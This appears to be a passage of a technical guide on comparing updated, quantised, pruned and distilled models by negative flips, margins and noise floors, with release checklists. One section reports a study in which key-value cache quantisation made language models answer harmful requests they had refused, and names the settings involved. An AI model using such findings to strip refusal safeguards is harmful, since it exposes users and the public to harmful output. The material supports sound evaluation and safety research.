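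Counts based on one answer per question are noisy if the deployed model samples its answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 each answer 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Qwen 3's overall accuracy was 2.8 points higher. Its accuracy was higher on 15.3 percent of the questions and lower on 12.7 percent, counting only changes larger than sampling noise by Cacioli's test. The median change on those questions was nine answers out of ten.

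For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared this method with single greedy answers. The greedy answers marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those were noise according to the ten-answer test. They also missed 179 of the 425 changes that the ten-answer test found. The number missed is probably too high, because for this pair the test counts any difference of two or more correct answers out of ten as real. If both versions get a question right half of the time, their scores will differ by at least two about half of the time by chance.

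Margins measured before an update give some warning of these losses. Sheng and Lu compared random negative flips with random answers that stayed right, using MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right. The negative flip had the smaller top-two logit margin 73 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the update. When the comparison also included questions that the old model got wrong, the figure fell to 54 to 59 percent, barely better than chance. Those questions often have small margins too, but they cannot become negative flips. The old margin is therefore little help in finding negative flips without labels.

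Mathematics and code answers are many tokens long, so Sheng and Lu used the old model's average confidence in its tokens instead of a margin. Even among answers the old model got right, a negative flip (an answer the updated model got wrong) had lower confidence than an answer that stayed right in only 44 to 70 percent of comparisons.

Evidence that a loss of margin predicts later failures is thin. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) changed margins on purpose. The old ImageNet classifier covered 500 classes and the new one covered 1,000. During training, a constant was added to the logits of the new classes, so an old class needed a larger lead over them to be predicted. The constant was removed after training. This cut the negative flip rate from 9.2 to 7.7 percent but raised the overall error rate from 32.9 to 34.1 percent. Adding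 distillation from the old model and from an ordinary new one lowered the negative flip rate to 6.1 percent without increasing the overall error.

These results fit the idea that shrinking margins cause negative flips, but the constant also makes the model choose new classes less often, which prevents some flips directly. Ricci and colleagues show the shrinkage only in a plot of a small model's internal representations, not input by input. Neither they nor Sheng and Lu checked whether answers that stayed correct after one update, but with a smaller margin, became wrong after the next. A team that stores the margins of several past versions could test this on its own model.

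### A release check in four steps

1. **Fix the inputs.** Before measuring the new model, choose a random sample of real inputs and a separate list of critical cases, where even one failure would be serious. For a seizure detector, the list might include recordings of rare seizure types.
2. **Apply a margin floor to the critical cases.** The new model must get each one right with a margin above a set minimum, whatever the old model's margin was. For boundary distances, showing this takes a proof, not just a failed attack.
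3. **Compute paired losses on the random sample.** Subtract the new margin from the old one on each input, and report the losses with the clean and robust negative flip rates. For language models, put the two models' output margins on a common scale first.
4. **Inspect the largest losses.** Include inputs that the new model still gets right.

The inspection should begin with a stronger attack on both models, because the largest measured losses are the most likely to contain measurement errors. The first attack may, for instance, have missed a weakness in the old model. Reviewers can then look for what the inputs that still show a loss have in common, such as their subject. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law.

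Anyone checking an updated model should also check whether a loss in one component affects the whole system. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied updates to retrievers, which find passages for a language model to use in its answers. When an updated retriever no longer found the relevant passages for a question, the final answer changed from right to wrong in only 15 to 21 percent of cases. In most of the others, the answer had already been wrong.

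### Justifying the thresholds

A margin floor should be based on the changes the model will face. If sensor noise alters pixel values by up to 0.02, the boundary distance should exceed 0.02. If the team plans to quantise the model and expects noise of 0.5 logits in the top-two gap, a floor of 1.2 logits keeps the chance of a flip on each critical case below 1 percent.

The limit on negative flips has to allow for ordinary variation between training runs. A limit of 1 percent would reject even a retrained copy of the ImageNet classifier that Yan and colleagues tested. A team can retrain the old model with a new random seed, count the negative flips, and use that count as the limit for the update. It can set a stricter limit if it uses a method such as PCT to reduce flips.

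Allowed losses can add up over several releases. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a diagnostic model with an allowed loss of 5 points in sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and in specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures switched roles at the next update. After eight such updates, both measures would be 5 points below the original, although each update stayed within the allowed loss relative to the previous version.

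Comparing each update with every approved version prevented this decline in the simulation. Comparing only with the first version could let a later update undo all the improvements made since. A fixed margin floor protects critical cases in a similar way. If each update may reduce a boundary distance by 0.005, six updates can take a case from 0.05 to 0.02, but a floor of 0.03 would stop the decline there.

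### How a test set wears out

A fixed test set becomes less reliable each time developers use its results to choose their next change, because they gradually fit the model to the test inputs. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned of this problem and proposed a method for reusing a test set safely.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the effect can be. In its simulation, a developer started with the best possible model, so all 50 proposed changes were harmful, and tested each one on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change passed, and made further changes in the same direction when one did. At least one harmful change passed in 75 percent of runs.

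The measure of performance was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the tests indicated an AUC gain of at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. The standard for passing must therefore become stricter to account for repeated tests, even when the scores are hidden.

A simple correction for every possible sequence of passes and failures kept false approvals within the intended 10 percent, but it blocked good updates. In a second simulation, with 800 cases and up to 15 mostly beneficial updates, it approved about two on average. The best of the new methods approved about 5.5, but requires developers to specify in advance how they plan to produce the updates.

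Inspecting the largest losses makes a test set unreliable sooner, because reviewers see individual inputs and can fix the model on exactly those. Replacing only the inspected inputs would bias the sample by removing the ones on which the update did worst. A team can instead draw two random samples, inspect the losses in one, and use the other only to decide whether to release the update. The team can then add the inspected inputs to a permanent list of known problems, which helps catch old faults that return but can no longer be used to estimate how often the model fails on new inputs.

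## Judging quantised and pruned models

Engineers quantise or prune a model to make it smaller or faster, and they usually want the compressed copy to behave like the original. The natural test of the copy is therefore how closely its answers match the original's. A copy can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers on many inputs.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

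Dutta and colleagues showed this for language models in 2024. They compared five 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, to several 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each. On seven standard tests, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, and in most cases within one. Yet up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one of the six quantisation methods kept these flips negligible. It stored the weights in 8 bits and left the rest of the calculation in 16.

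If changes from one wrong option to another also counted as flips, the number of flips would rise by 19 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, and by 43 percent on MMLU.

Pruned models behaved the same way. Removing more of the last layers of a Llama 2 model raised flips on MMLU almost linearly but changed accuracy little. Removing individual weights also raised flips steadily.

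The number of bits was a poor guide to how much quantisation changed a model. In the larger Yi model, an 8-bit method that rounds both the weights and the intermediate values changed 36.4 percent of the right answers on MMLU, while a 4-bit method that rounds only the weights changed 3.4 percent.

To see whether flips matter in free-form text, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-part requests. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six quantised versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Several quantised versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's grading. That noise also weakens the evidence from the small drops in the larger models.

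### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It is surprising that accuracy holds up, because on a question with four options a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues use the top-two margin, measured in probabilities, to explain why the changes in each direction still balance. The table gives average margins on MMLU and the share of answers that one 4-bit method changed.

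| Model | Margin when right | Margin when wrong | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi, 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi, 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Wrong answers have smaller margins than right ones, so the same disturbance changes a larger share of them. When a wrong answer changes, it becomes the right one more than a third of the time, because the model assigns unequal probabilities to the remaining options.

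Suppose the 70B model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At the rates in the table, quantisation changes 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 become right, the model gains about 26 right answers and loses 30. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although about 56 answers have switched between right and wrong. If a third of the 53 become right, accuracy falls by 1.2 points.

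Later studies found the same cancellation elsewhere. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) report in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* that up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased while overall bias scores did not change. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) asked a 27-billion-parameter model 31,275 questions. A 4-bit copy answered 1,000 of them differently. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, so the number of right answers fell by six.

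### Margins on questions that every version gets right

The balance does not always hold. In *HiFA4*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) quantised only attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes a new one. They simulated 4-bit arithmetic for a chip not yet on sale and left the rest of the model in 16 bits. They compared the original with a direct 4-bit version and with their own corrected version, HiFA4. The table shows results for three models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU.

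| Model and version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | All changed answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, direct | 696 | 642 | 13.9% | −0.4 points |
| Mistral-7B, corrected | 408 | 433 | 9.1% | +0.2 points |
| Phi-4B, direct | 943 | 558 | 15.0% | −2.7 points |
| Phi-4B, corrected | 493 | 397 | 8.9% | −0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, direct | 976 | 514 | 14.8% | −3.3 points |
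| Llama 3.1-8B, corrected | 468 | 429 | 9.1% | −0.3 points |

Direct quantisation changed about the same share of answers in all three models, but Llama's accuracy fell eight times as much as Mistral's. The corrected versions stay within 0.7 points of their originals' accuracy but still change about one answer in eleven.

One reason for the imbalance may be that some rounding errors always push in the same direction. Attention computes a weighted average. If the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rounding turns them into 0.47, 0.28 and 0.19, they add up to 0.94. Dividing by the original total of 1 makes the average 6 percent too small. Dong and colleagues checked 3.6 million blocks of this calculation in the first layer of Qwen3-8B and found that rounding lowered the total in every one, by a median of 6.4 percent. HiFA4 divides by the total of the rounded weights instead of the original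 total.

For Qwen3-8B, the researchers also compared top-two logit margins, using only questions that all three versions answered correctly. Direct quantisation shifted the margins down on both HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The corrected version's margins nearly matched the original's on TruthfulQA and recovered part of the loss on HellaSwag.

Restricting the comparison in this way removes the effect of accuracy, but it also drops the questions on which quantisation did the most damage. Suppose a group of right answers each have a margin of 0.3, and quantisation adds 0.5 to half of them and subtracts 0.5 from the rest. The answers whose margins fall to −0.2 become wrong and leave the comparison, while the others remain with a margin of 0.8. Random noise alone would therefore make small margins look larger among the remaining questions. Dong and colleagues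 found smaller margins despite this bias, so the loss is probably real.

The size of the shift in margins is unknown because the paper shows it only in a plot. The plot also uses raw logits, so some of the shift could come from all the logits shrinking uniformly, which changes no answer. The researchers measured the flips and the lost answers, but the claim that smaller margins make the remaining answers less robust is an inference, because they compared margins only on unaltered questions.

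According to the paper's summary, direct quantisation loses 1.12 points of accuracy on average, and HiFA4 recovers 37.5 percent of that loss. But the accuracies listed for the four tests imply that the average loss is about 2.9 points and that HiFA4 recovers about three quarters of it.

### Extra errors behind a flat score

A multiple-choice test shows which answers changed, but an agent that takes many steps can recover from a mistake, so its final score may hide the damage. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* measured this in a simulated telecoms help desk, where an agent solves customers' problems by calling software tools. Gemma-4-31B handled 456 conversations with 16-bit weights and 456 with 4-bit weights.

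| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools the agent does not have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Success after at least one failed call | 55% | 55% |
| Conversations that ran out of allowed errors | 5 | 46 |

The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, so most of the extra errors don't affect the score. When the researchers rescored the recorded conversations, counting any with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

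Nearly all the wrong calls named real tools that only the customer could use, such as a speed test on the customer's phone. The earlier comparison of tool names showed that the original model already made the same mistakes. Qwen-3.6-27B rarely made them, and its error rate rose only from 0.38 to 0.47 percent of calls. But a high initial rate does not guarantee a clear increase, since a second Gemma model went from 19.3 to 23.1 percent, a difference that could be chance. Across ten combinations of model and task, the error rate clearly rose in two.

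The researchers propose that quantisation adds noise to the logits, which reverses choices where the margin was small because a wrong tool was already a close second. They did not test this explanation directly. The logs contain no token probabilities, so margins could not be measured from them, and the two versions held different conversations, so the researchers could not count how often the choice changed on identical inputs.

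The noise model explains why old mistakes recur, but not fully why the number of errors doubled. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a margin also turns narrowly wrong choices into right ones. Under the paper's formula, such noise adds errors when the margin is just above zero, removes them when it is just below, and adds none at an exact tie. For errors to double, the original model must have had many more narrowly right choices than narrowly wrong ones, or quantisation must have pushed the margins in one direction. Repetition also inflates the count. In one published transcript, the 4-bit agent makes the same invalid call ten times in a row, so one bad decision can count as ten errors.

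### Refusals lost to a compressed memory

While a language model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache. For long texts this cache can take up most of the memory, so operators often quantise it and leave the weights alone. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested how this affects refusals of harmful requests. They sent 520 such requests to each model and used a separate model to classify each response. They then measured the fraction of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance, which is a negative flip rate with refusal as the correct answer.

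| Model | Refusals lost at 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |

Operators often check a quantised model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. This check would have missed Mistral's loss of 50 of its 328 refusals at 4 bits, because its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. It would have caught Qwen's collapse, because Qwen's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. It would also have raised a false alarm about Llama, whose perplexity rose at 3 bits while its refusals held.

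How a method rounds matters as much as how many bits it uses. Giving each channel of the keys its own rounding scale cut Gemma's losses at 2 bits from 91.8 to 2.9 percent. Keeping only the first two layers of Qwen's cache in 16 bits cut its losses at 4 bits from 90.3 to 1.9 percent. Even 8 bits can be too few. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, Qwen lost 30.3 percent of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7.1 percent with another.

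To explain the sudden collapses, Xu and colleagues model refusal as a linear classifier. A request's margin is how far its internal representation lies on the refusing side of a boundary, and quantisation adds normally distributed noise to that margin. The probability that a refusal flips is then the same function of margin and noise as for any other decision. If all refused requests have similar margins, few flip until the noise reaches the size of those margins, and then many flip at once. If the margins are spread out, refusals disappear gradually. Gemma's jump from 0.8 to 91.8 percent looks like the first case.

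But the margin model cannot produce a jump that large. Noise centred on zero reverses a positive margin less than half the time, however strong it is, so the predicted loss never exceeds 50 percent, but half of the figures in the table are higher. In those cases quantisation must have pushed the models consistently towards compliance or damaged them more broadly. Another model, Yi-1.5-9B, shows evidence of broad damage. At 2 bits it complied with 54.9 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0 to 85.2 percent, so it had largely lost the ability to tell the two apart. The margin model is more plausible for small losses such as Mistral's at 4 bits.

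### Does quantisation preserve robustness?

All these studies compare answers to the same unaltered inputs. When researchers alter the inputs, they reach conflicting conclusions about quantisation. In the verified comparisons by Baninajjar and colleagues, the original network usually had larger margins than its quantised and pruned copies. Duncan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that quantisation largely preserves robustness. A verification study from 2023 found that quantisation improves robustness, but only when the input change exceeds a certain size.

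These findings need not contradict each other, because a verified difference in margin can be tiny. For the smallest changes to digit images, the original network's margin was on average at most 0.02 logits larger than its quantised copy's. That difference raises the odds of the right answer against a rival by at most about 2 percent, which will rarely affect a decision. For larger changes, the average bounds do not show which network has the larger margin. The quantised results are therefore compatible with preserved robustness.

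Pruning had a much larger effect. The original's margin was on average about 1.9 logits larger than its pruned copy's, which makes its odds of the right answer nearly seven times as high. This does not prove that the pruned network is easier to fool, because pruning may have shrunk all its logits.

The two networks' robustness curves may also cross. Suppose an original network and its quantised copy both classify four images correctly. The original has a boundary distance of 0.030 on each image, and the copy has distances of 0.010, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.050.

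| Size of change | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, quantised | Apparent effect of quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 0.020 | 100% | 75% | harmful |
| 0.040 | 0% | 50% | helpful |

Three teams that each tested one of these sizes would reach three different conclusions about the same two networks.

Attacks can also make a quantised network look more robust than it is. Rounding inside the network can mask the gradients that many attacks rely on. Some tests also reuse altered images that fooled the original network. The quantised copy may resist these images because they target the original's decision boundary, yet be just as vulnerable to images designed for it.

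### Flips that occur without quantisation

Some decisions change even when nobody has altered the model. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, bf16 can represent only even integers between 256 and 512. If the computer rounds after each step, 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256, because rounding removes each 1. Adding the two ones first gives 258. The order can depend on the engine (the program that runs the model), the batch size (how many requests the engine processes together), and the kernel (the low-level routine that does the arithmetic).

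Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects on two models that choose from a fixed list of options. The table shows how many decisions changed, out of 2,400 from twelve public tests. The last four rows compare a quantised copy with the 16-bit model in the same engine.

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
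| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The noise floor is the largest number of flips from a source other than quantisation. Every 4-bit copy is well above it. The 8-bit copies in llama.cpp are barely above it, with 21 flips against a floor of 20 and 25 against a floor of 22, although llama.cpp gave identical results after a restart.

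Before looking at the quantisation results, the researchers predicted that 8-bit quantisation in vLLM would change no more decisions than restarting the 16-bit model, and that switching to a new engine would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantisation. Both predictions were wrong for both the 9B and 27B models.

One restart is not enough to measure the noise floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit version of the 27B model three times. The second and third runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, and each differed from the first on 22. The three runs differed from the original model on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, so the noise affected which decisions flipped far more than how many.

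Flip counts from different sources also cannot simply be added together. In the 9B model, 8-bit quantisation in vLLM flipped 51 decisions. Comparing the same 8-bit copy with a 16-bit model in a different engine gave 47 flips, because the effects of changing precision and engine partly cancelled. A test that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

The main source of noise may differ between systems, so an engineer can't assume that a noise floor measured on one applies to another. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) measured the floor for Qwen3-8B in vLLM by KL divergence. Using other kernels or splitting the model across processors gave a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 per 768-token text. Reruns with the same kernels were identical, and batch size barely mattered. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that a different batch size flipped about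 as many decisions as a different kernel, but they tested this in another engine, which pads short texts to the length of the longest in the batch. They also found evidence that kernel selection didn't cause their restart noise.

vLLM has a mode that removes the effect of batching by fixing the order of additions. In one test with 32 simultaneous requests, it ran at 55 percent of the normal speed. That may be too slow for everyday service but acceptable for an evaluation.

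### Comparing a copy with its original

These results suggest the following order of work.

1. **Run both models under the same conditions.** Use one engine, the same inputs and the same batch size, and record which kernels run. Take the original's own answers as the reference, and keep the correct answers for the accuracy count.
2. **Measure the noise floor.** Restart each model at least twice, so that there are three runs to compare, and repeat the test with another batch size. Report the largest number of flips between any two runs of the same model.
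3. **Count flips in three groups.** Report changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another, next to the change in accuracy.
4. **Compare the margins input by input.** Put the logits on a common scale first. Report the differences for all inputs and also for those that both models get right.
5. **Test critical behaviour separately.** Refusals and tool calls can deteriorate while general scores stay level.

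Margins can also vary between runs of the same model. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that a single logit could differ by up to 0.94 between two vLLM runs of an 8-bit model with identical settings. A team should therefore measure how much margins differ between two runs of the same model before interpreting the differences between the original and its quantised or pruned copy.

On the full set of questions, the 4-bit copy of the 27B model in llama.cpp lost 0.02 points of accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it changed 1,000 answers, 436 of them for the worse. A change of engine, the largest other source of flips on those questions, altered 156. That is the floor here, and the copy flipped about 6.4 times as many answers. No restarts were available for the full set, so the true floor could be higher.

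Whether 436 worse answers are acceptable depends on the use. Dutta and colleagues note that accuracy may be enough if the real task closely resembles the test. The flips matter more for a service whose customers expect the same answer as last week.

A team can also avoid many flips by sending uncertain cases to the original model. For the 9B model, the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3 percent of the questions, and these accounted for 86 to 90 percent of the 4-bit flips. Sending 17 to 18 percent of the public questions to the original raised agreement with it to between 99.5 and 99.7 percent. On the researchers' own business data, the share sent on was 26 to 30 percent, so a team has to set the threshold using its own inputs.

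## Judging distilled models

A quantised or pruned copy is made from the original's weights, but a distilled student is usually trained from scratch on the teacher's outputs. Its logits can be on a different scale from the teacher's, and its decision boundary can be in a different place even if the two models give the same answers. Raw output margins are especially unreliable for distilled models because the temperature used in training can multiply them many times.

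### What a student copies

Ordinary training uses only the correct class for each example, while distillation trains a student model on soft labels, which are the probabilities a teacher model gives to each class. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel et al., 2015) describes a badly written 7 to which a teacher gives a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. The student can learn from this soft label that the two digits look alike, which it couldn't learn from the label "7" alone.

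A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one option, so its soft labels add little. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 spreads the probability out. In the refund example, a temperature of 5 changes the four probabilities from 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 to 0.330, 0.262, 0.244 and 0.164. The order stays the same, but the less likely options have more influence on training.

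Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, write the usual loss as

α × t² × KL(student, teacher) + (1 − α) × cross-entropy(student, correct option),

where both models' logits are divided by the temperature t. The first term is the KL divergence between the two models' softened probabilities, and the second is the ordinary training loss. The weight α sets the balance between them. Dividing by t also weakens the training signal from the first term, and the factor t² compensates for this. After training, engineers set the temperature back to 1.

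### When temperature inflates the margin

For two options, a model that gives the leader probability p at temperature T has a logit gap of

gap = T × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a student learns at temperature 20 and matches its soft labels exactly. The result depends on how the teacher learned.

| | Teacher trained at 1 | Teacher trained at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability during its own training | 0.99 | 0.99 |
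| Soft label at temperature 20 | 0.557 | 0.99 |
| Student's logit gap | 4.6 | 92 |

The first teacher has a logit gap of 4.6, and its student copies it. The second teacher had to reach 0.99 with its logits divided by 20, so its logits grew about 20 times as large, and its student copies them. At temperature 1, the second student gives the other option a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

A high temperature therefore inflates margins if the targets are nearly certain at that temperature. The correct-option term in the loss above can have the same effect, because it rewards near-certainty after the division by t. A student that only imitates an ordinary teacher's softened outputs, and does so well, should keep roughly the teacher's scale.

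### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues used distillation to defend against attacks. In their method, defensive distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture and both train at a high temperature. The aim is robustness rather than a smaller model. They altered 100 images from each data set, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
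|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Attack success, temperature 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Attack success, temperature 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. On MNIST, the average share of input features that the attack had to change rose from 1.55 to 14.08 percent. This suggested that the decision boundary had moved away from the images.

The theoretical argument was that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to persist after the temperature returned to 1, since the weights stay the same, but wrote that the point needed further formal analysis. The assumption of fixed logits is the weak step, because training at temperature T makes the logits about T times larger, which cancels the softmax's division by T.

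Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the defence failed. A standard attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of MNIST images once they corrected for the size of the logits and made two smaller changes to the attack. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), measured how much distillation inflated the logits. The absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with distillation at temperature 100, about 83 times as much.

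Boundary distances rose far less. With stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image, the average Euclidean change needed to reach the easiest wrong class was:

| | Without distillation | With distillation at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The CIFAR-10 distance doubled to 0.36, but from a very low level. A change of 0.36 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers alters each by less than two brightness steps. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of only −0.05 between temperature and average distance.

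The earlier attack failed because the distilled model's large logits masked its gradients. Those logits also produced the larger margins, so the margins and the failed attack were not independent signs of robustness. A tester who sees both in a distilled model needs to try an attack that does not depend on logit scale before trusting either.

### Verified margins of small students

The same question of scale arises for the distilled networks that Baninajjar and colleagues verified. They trained these 20-neuron students at temperatures from 1 to 9. The students' logit gaps exceeded the original network's by an average of about 19 on MNIST (standard deviation about 23) and 5.9 on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation about 5). At higher temperatures, the researchers proved that the student had a larger margin than the original on a greater share of MNIST images.

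Baninajjar and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures tend to improve margins, and they consider distillation a good way to make compact networks. Part of this conclusion holds regardless of scale, because each proof of a larger gap also guarantees that the student is correct wherever the original model is.

It is less clear that the student's decisions are also harder to change. A lead of 19 logits multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 180 million, and it is hard to believe that a network of 20 neurons achieved this by using better evidence. Its logits may instead be inflated, which is consistent with the rise with temperature. But if these students mainly imitated softened outputs from ordinary teachers, temperature alone should not have inflated their logits. The small students may have imitated the teachers poorly, or the correct-option term may have contributed.

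Rescaling multiplies a gap and how much it varies when the input changes by the same factor, so the published bounds allow a rough check. For MNIST changes of up to 0.001, the separate bounds for the original and its quantised copy span 1.01 logits in total, or about 0.5 each. The bounds for the original and a student span 1.34, which leaves about 0.83 for the student, or 1.6 times the original's share. On CIFAR-10, the student's gap varies about 16 times as much as the original's.

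Dividing each gap by its variation gives a crude estimate of relative boundary distance. By this estimate, inputs lie farther from the student's decision boundary than from the original's if the original's gaps average less than about 30 logits on MNIST, or about 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The student's larger margin could therefore reflect greater robustness on MNIST but mostly scale on CIFAR-10.

Measuring both networks' boundary distances on the same images would show which of the two explanations is right. A tester should be able to compute the student's distance exactly, because 20 ReLUs have at most about a million on-off patterns. The tester could then compare that distance with the upper and lower bounds on the original's.

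The medical data are another reason for caution. On seizure recordings, networks distilled at temperature 5 averaged 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.7 percent for the originals. On heartbeat recordings, the distilled networks were also less accurate (89.7 versus 92.2 percent), but they more often had the larger proven margins. The margin comparison covers only correctly classified recordings, so it leaves out the distilled networks' extra errors, which would matter most to a patient choosing a seizure detector.

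### Whether students inherit boundary distance

A student model can copy a robust teacher's answers without becoming robust itself. Goldblum and colleagues used only unaltered images to distill several teachers into MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack, so any accuracy they reported above zero is an upper bound on the true value.

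| Teacher and data | Teacher accuracy | Teacher robust accuracy | Student accuracy | Student robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 94.75% | 0% | 93.53% | 0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES training, CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |
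| WideResNet, adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 59.9% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

WideResNet is a much larger network than ResNet18, and TRADES is another method of robust training. The student of the smaller robust teacher kept most of its teacher's robustness, while the students of the larger ones lost most of it. The student in the third row is 8 points more accurate than its teacher but kept almost none of its teacher's robustness, so anyone who tested it only on unaltered images would have judged it an improvement.

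A student that matches its teacher's outputs on the training images has the same logit gaps at those points, but the gaps may shrink at a different rate around them, so its distance to the decision boundary may differ. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) therefore trains the student to match the teacher's input gradients as well as its outputs. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such a student is at least as robust as its teacher.

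Goldblum and colleagues propose adversarially robust distillation, which alters training images to fool the student. It then trains the student's probabilities on the altered image to match the teacher's on the original. With the robust ResNet18 teacher, this raised the student's robust accuracy from 38.21 to 50.22 percent, higher than the teacher's 44.46 percent.

Later work found that this kind of training still depends heavily on the choice of teacher. In the experiments of *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), even the most robust teachers could produce students with poor robustness. The results showed no consistent trend across teacher architectures, so the common explanation that a small student lacks the capacity to imitate a large teacher cannot be the whole explanation.

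Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training examples that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. They prove in a theoretical model that a teacher's confident labels on these examples make the student memorise noise, which eventually outweighs the robust patterns it has learned. An uncertain teacher suppresses this memorisation. In their experiments, the teacher's uncertainty on such examples was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. Large teacher margins can therefore harm a student's robustness, so engineers need to measure the student's boundary distance instead of assuming it follows the teacher's.

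### Distillation as a repair

Distillation can also repair a model after pruning. Khan and Tiwari deleted the top 12 of Laya's 28 layers and trained the remaining 16 for two epochs on 2,818 synthetic cases. They trained one version on the original model's probabilities and another on the stored labels. The table gives separate results for familiar items, a new task whose answer options were not in the training data, and public benchmark questions.

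| 16-layer model | Accuracy, familiar items | Decisions changed, familiar items | Decisions changed, new task | Decisions changed, public questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 54.6% | 44.0% | 25.3% | 62.5% |
| Trained on labels | 88.1% | 9.7% | 15.4% | 44.4% |
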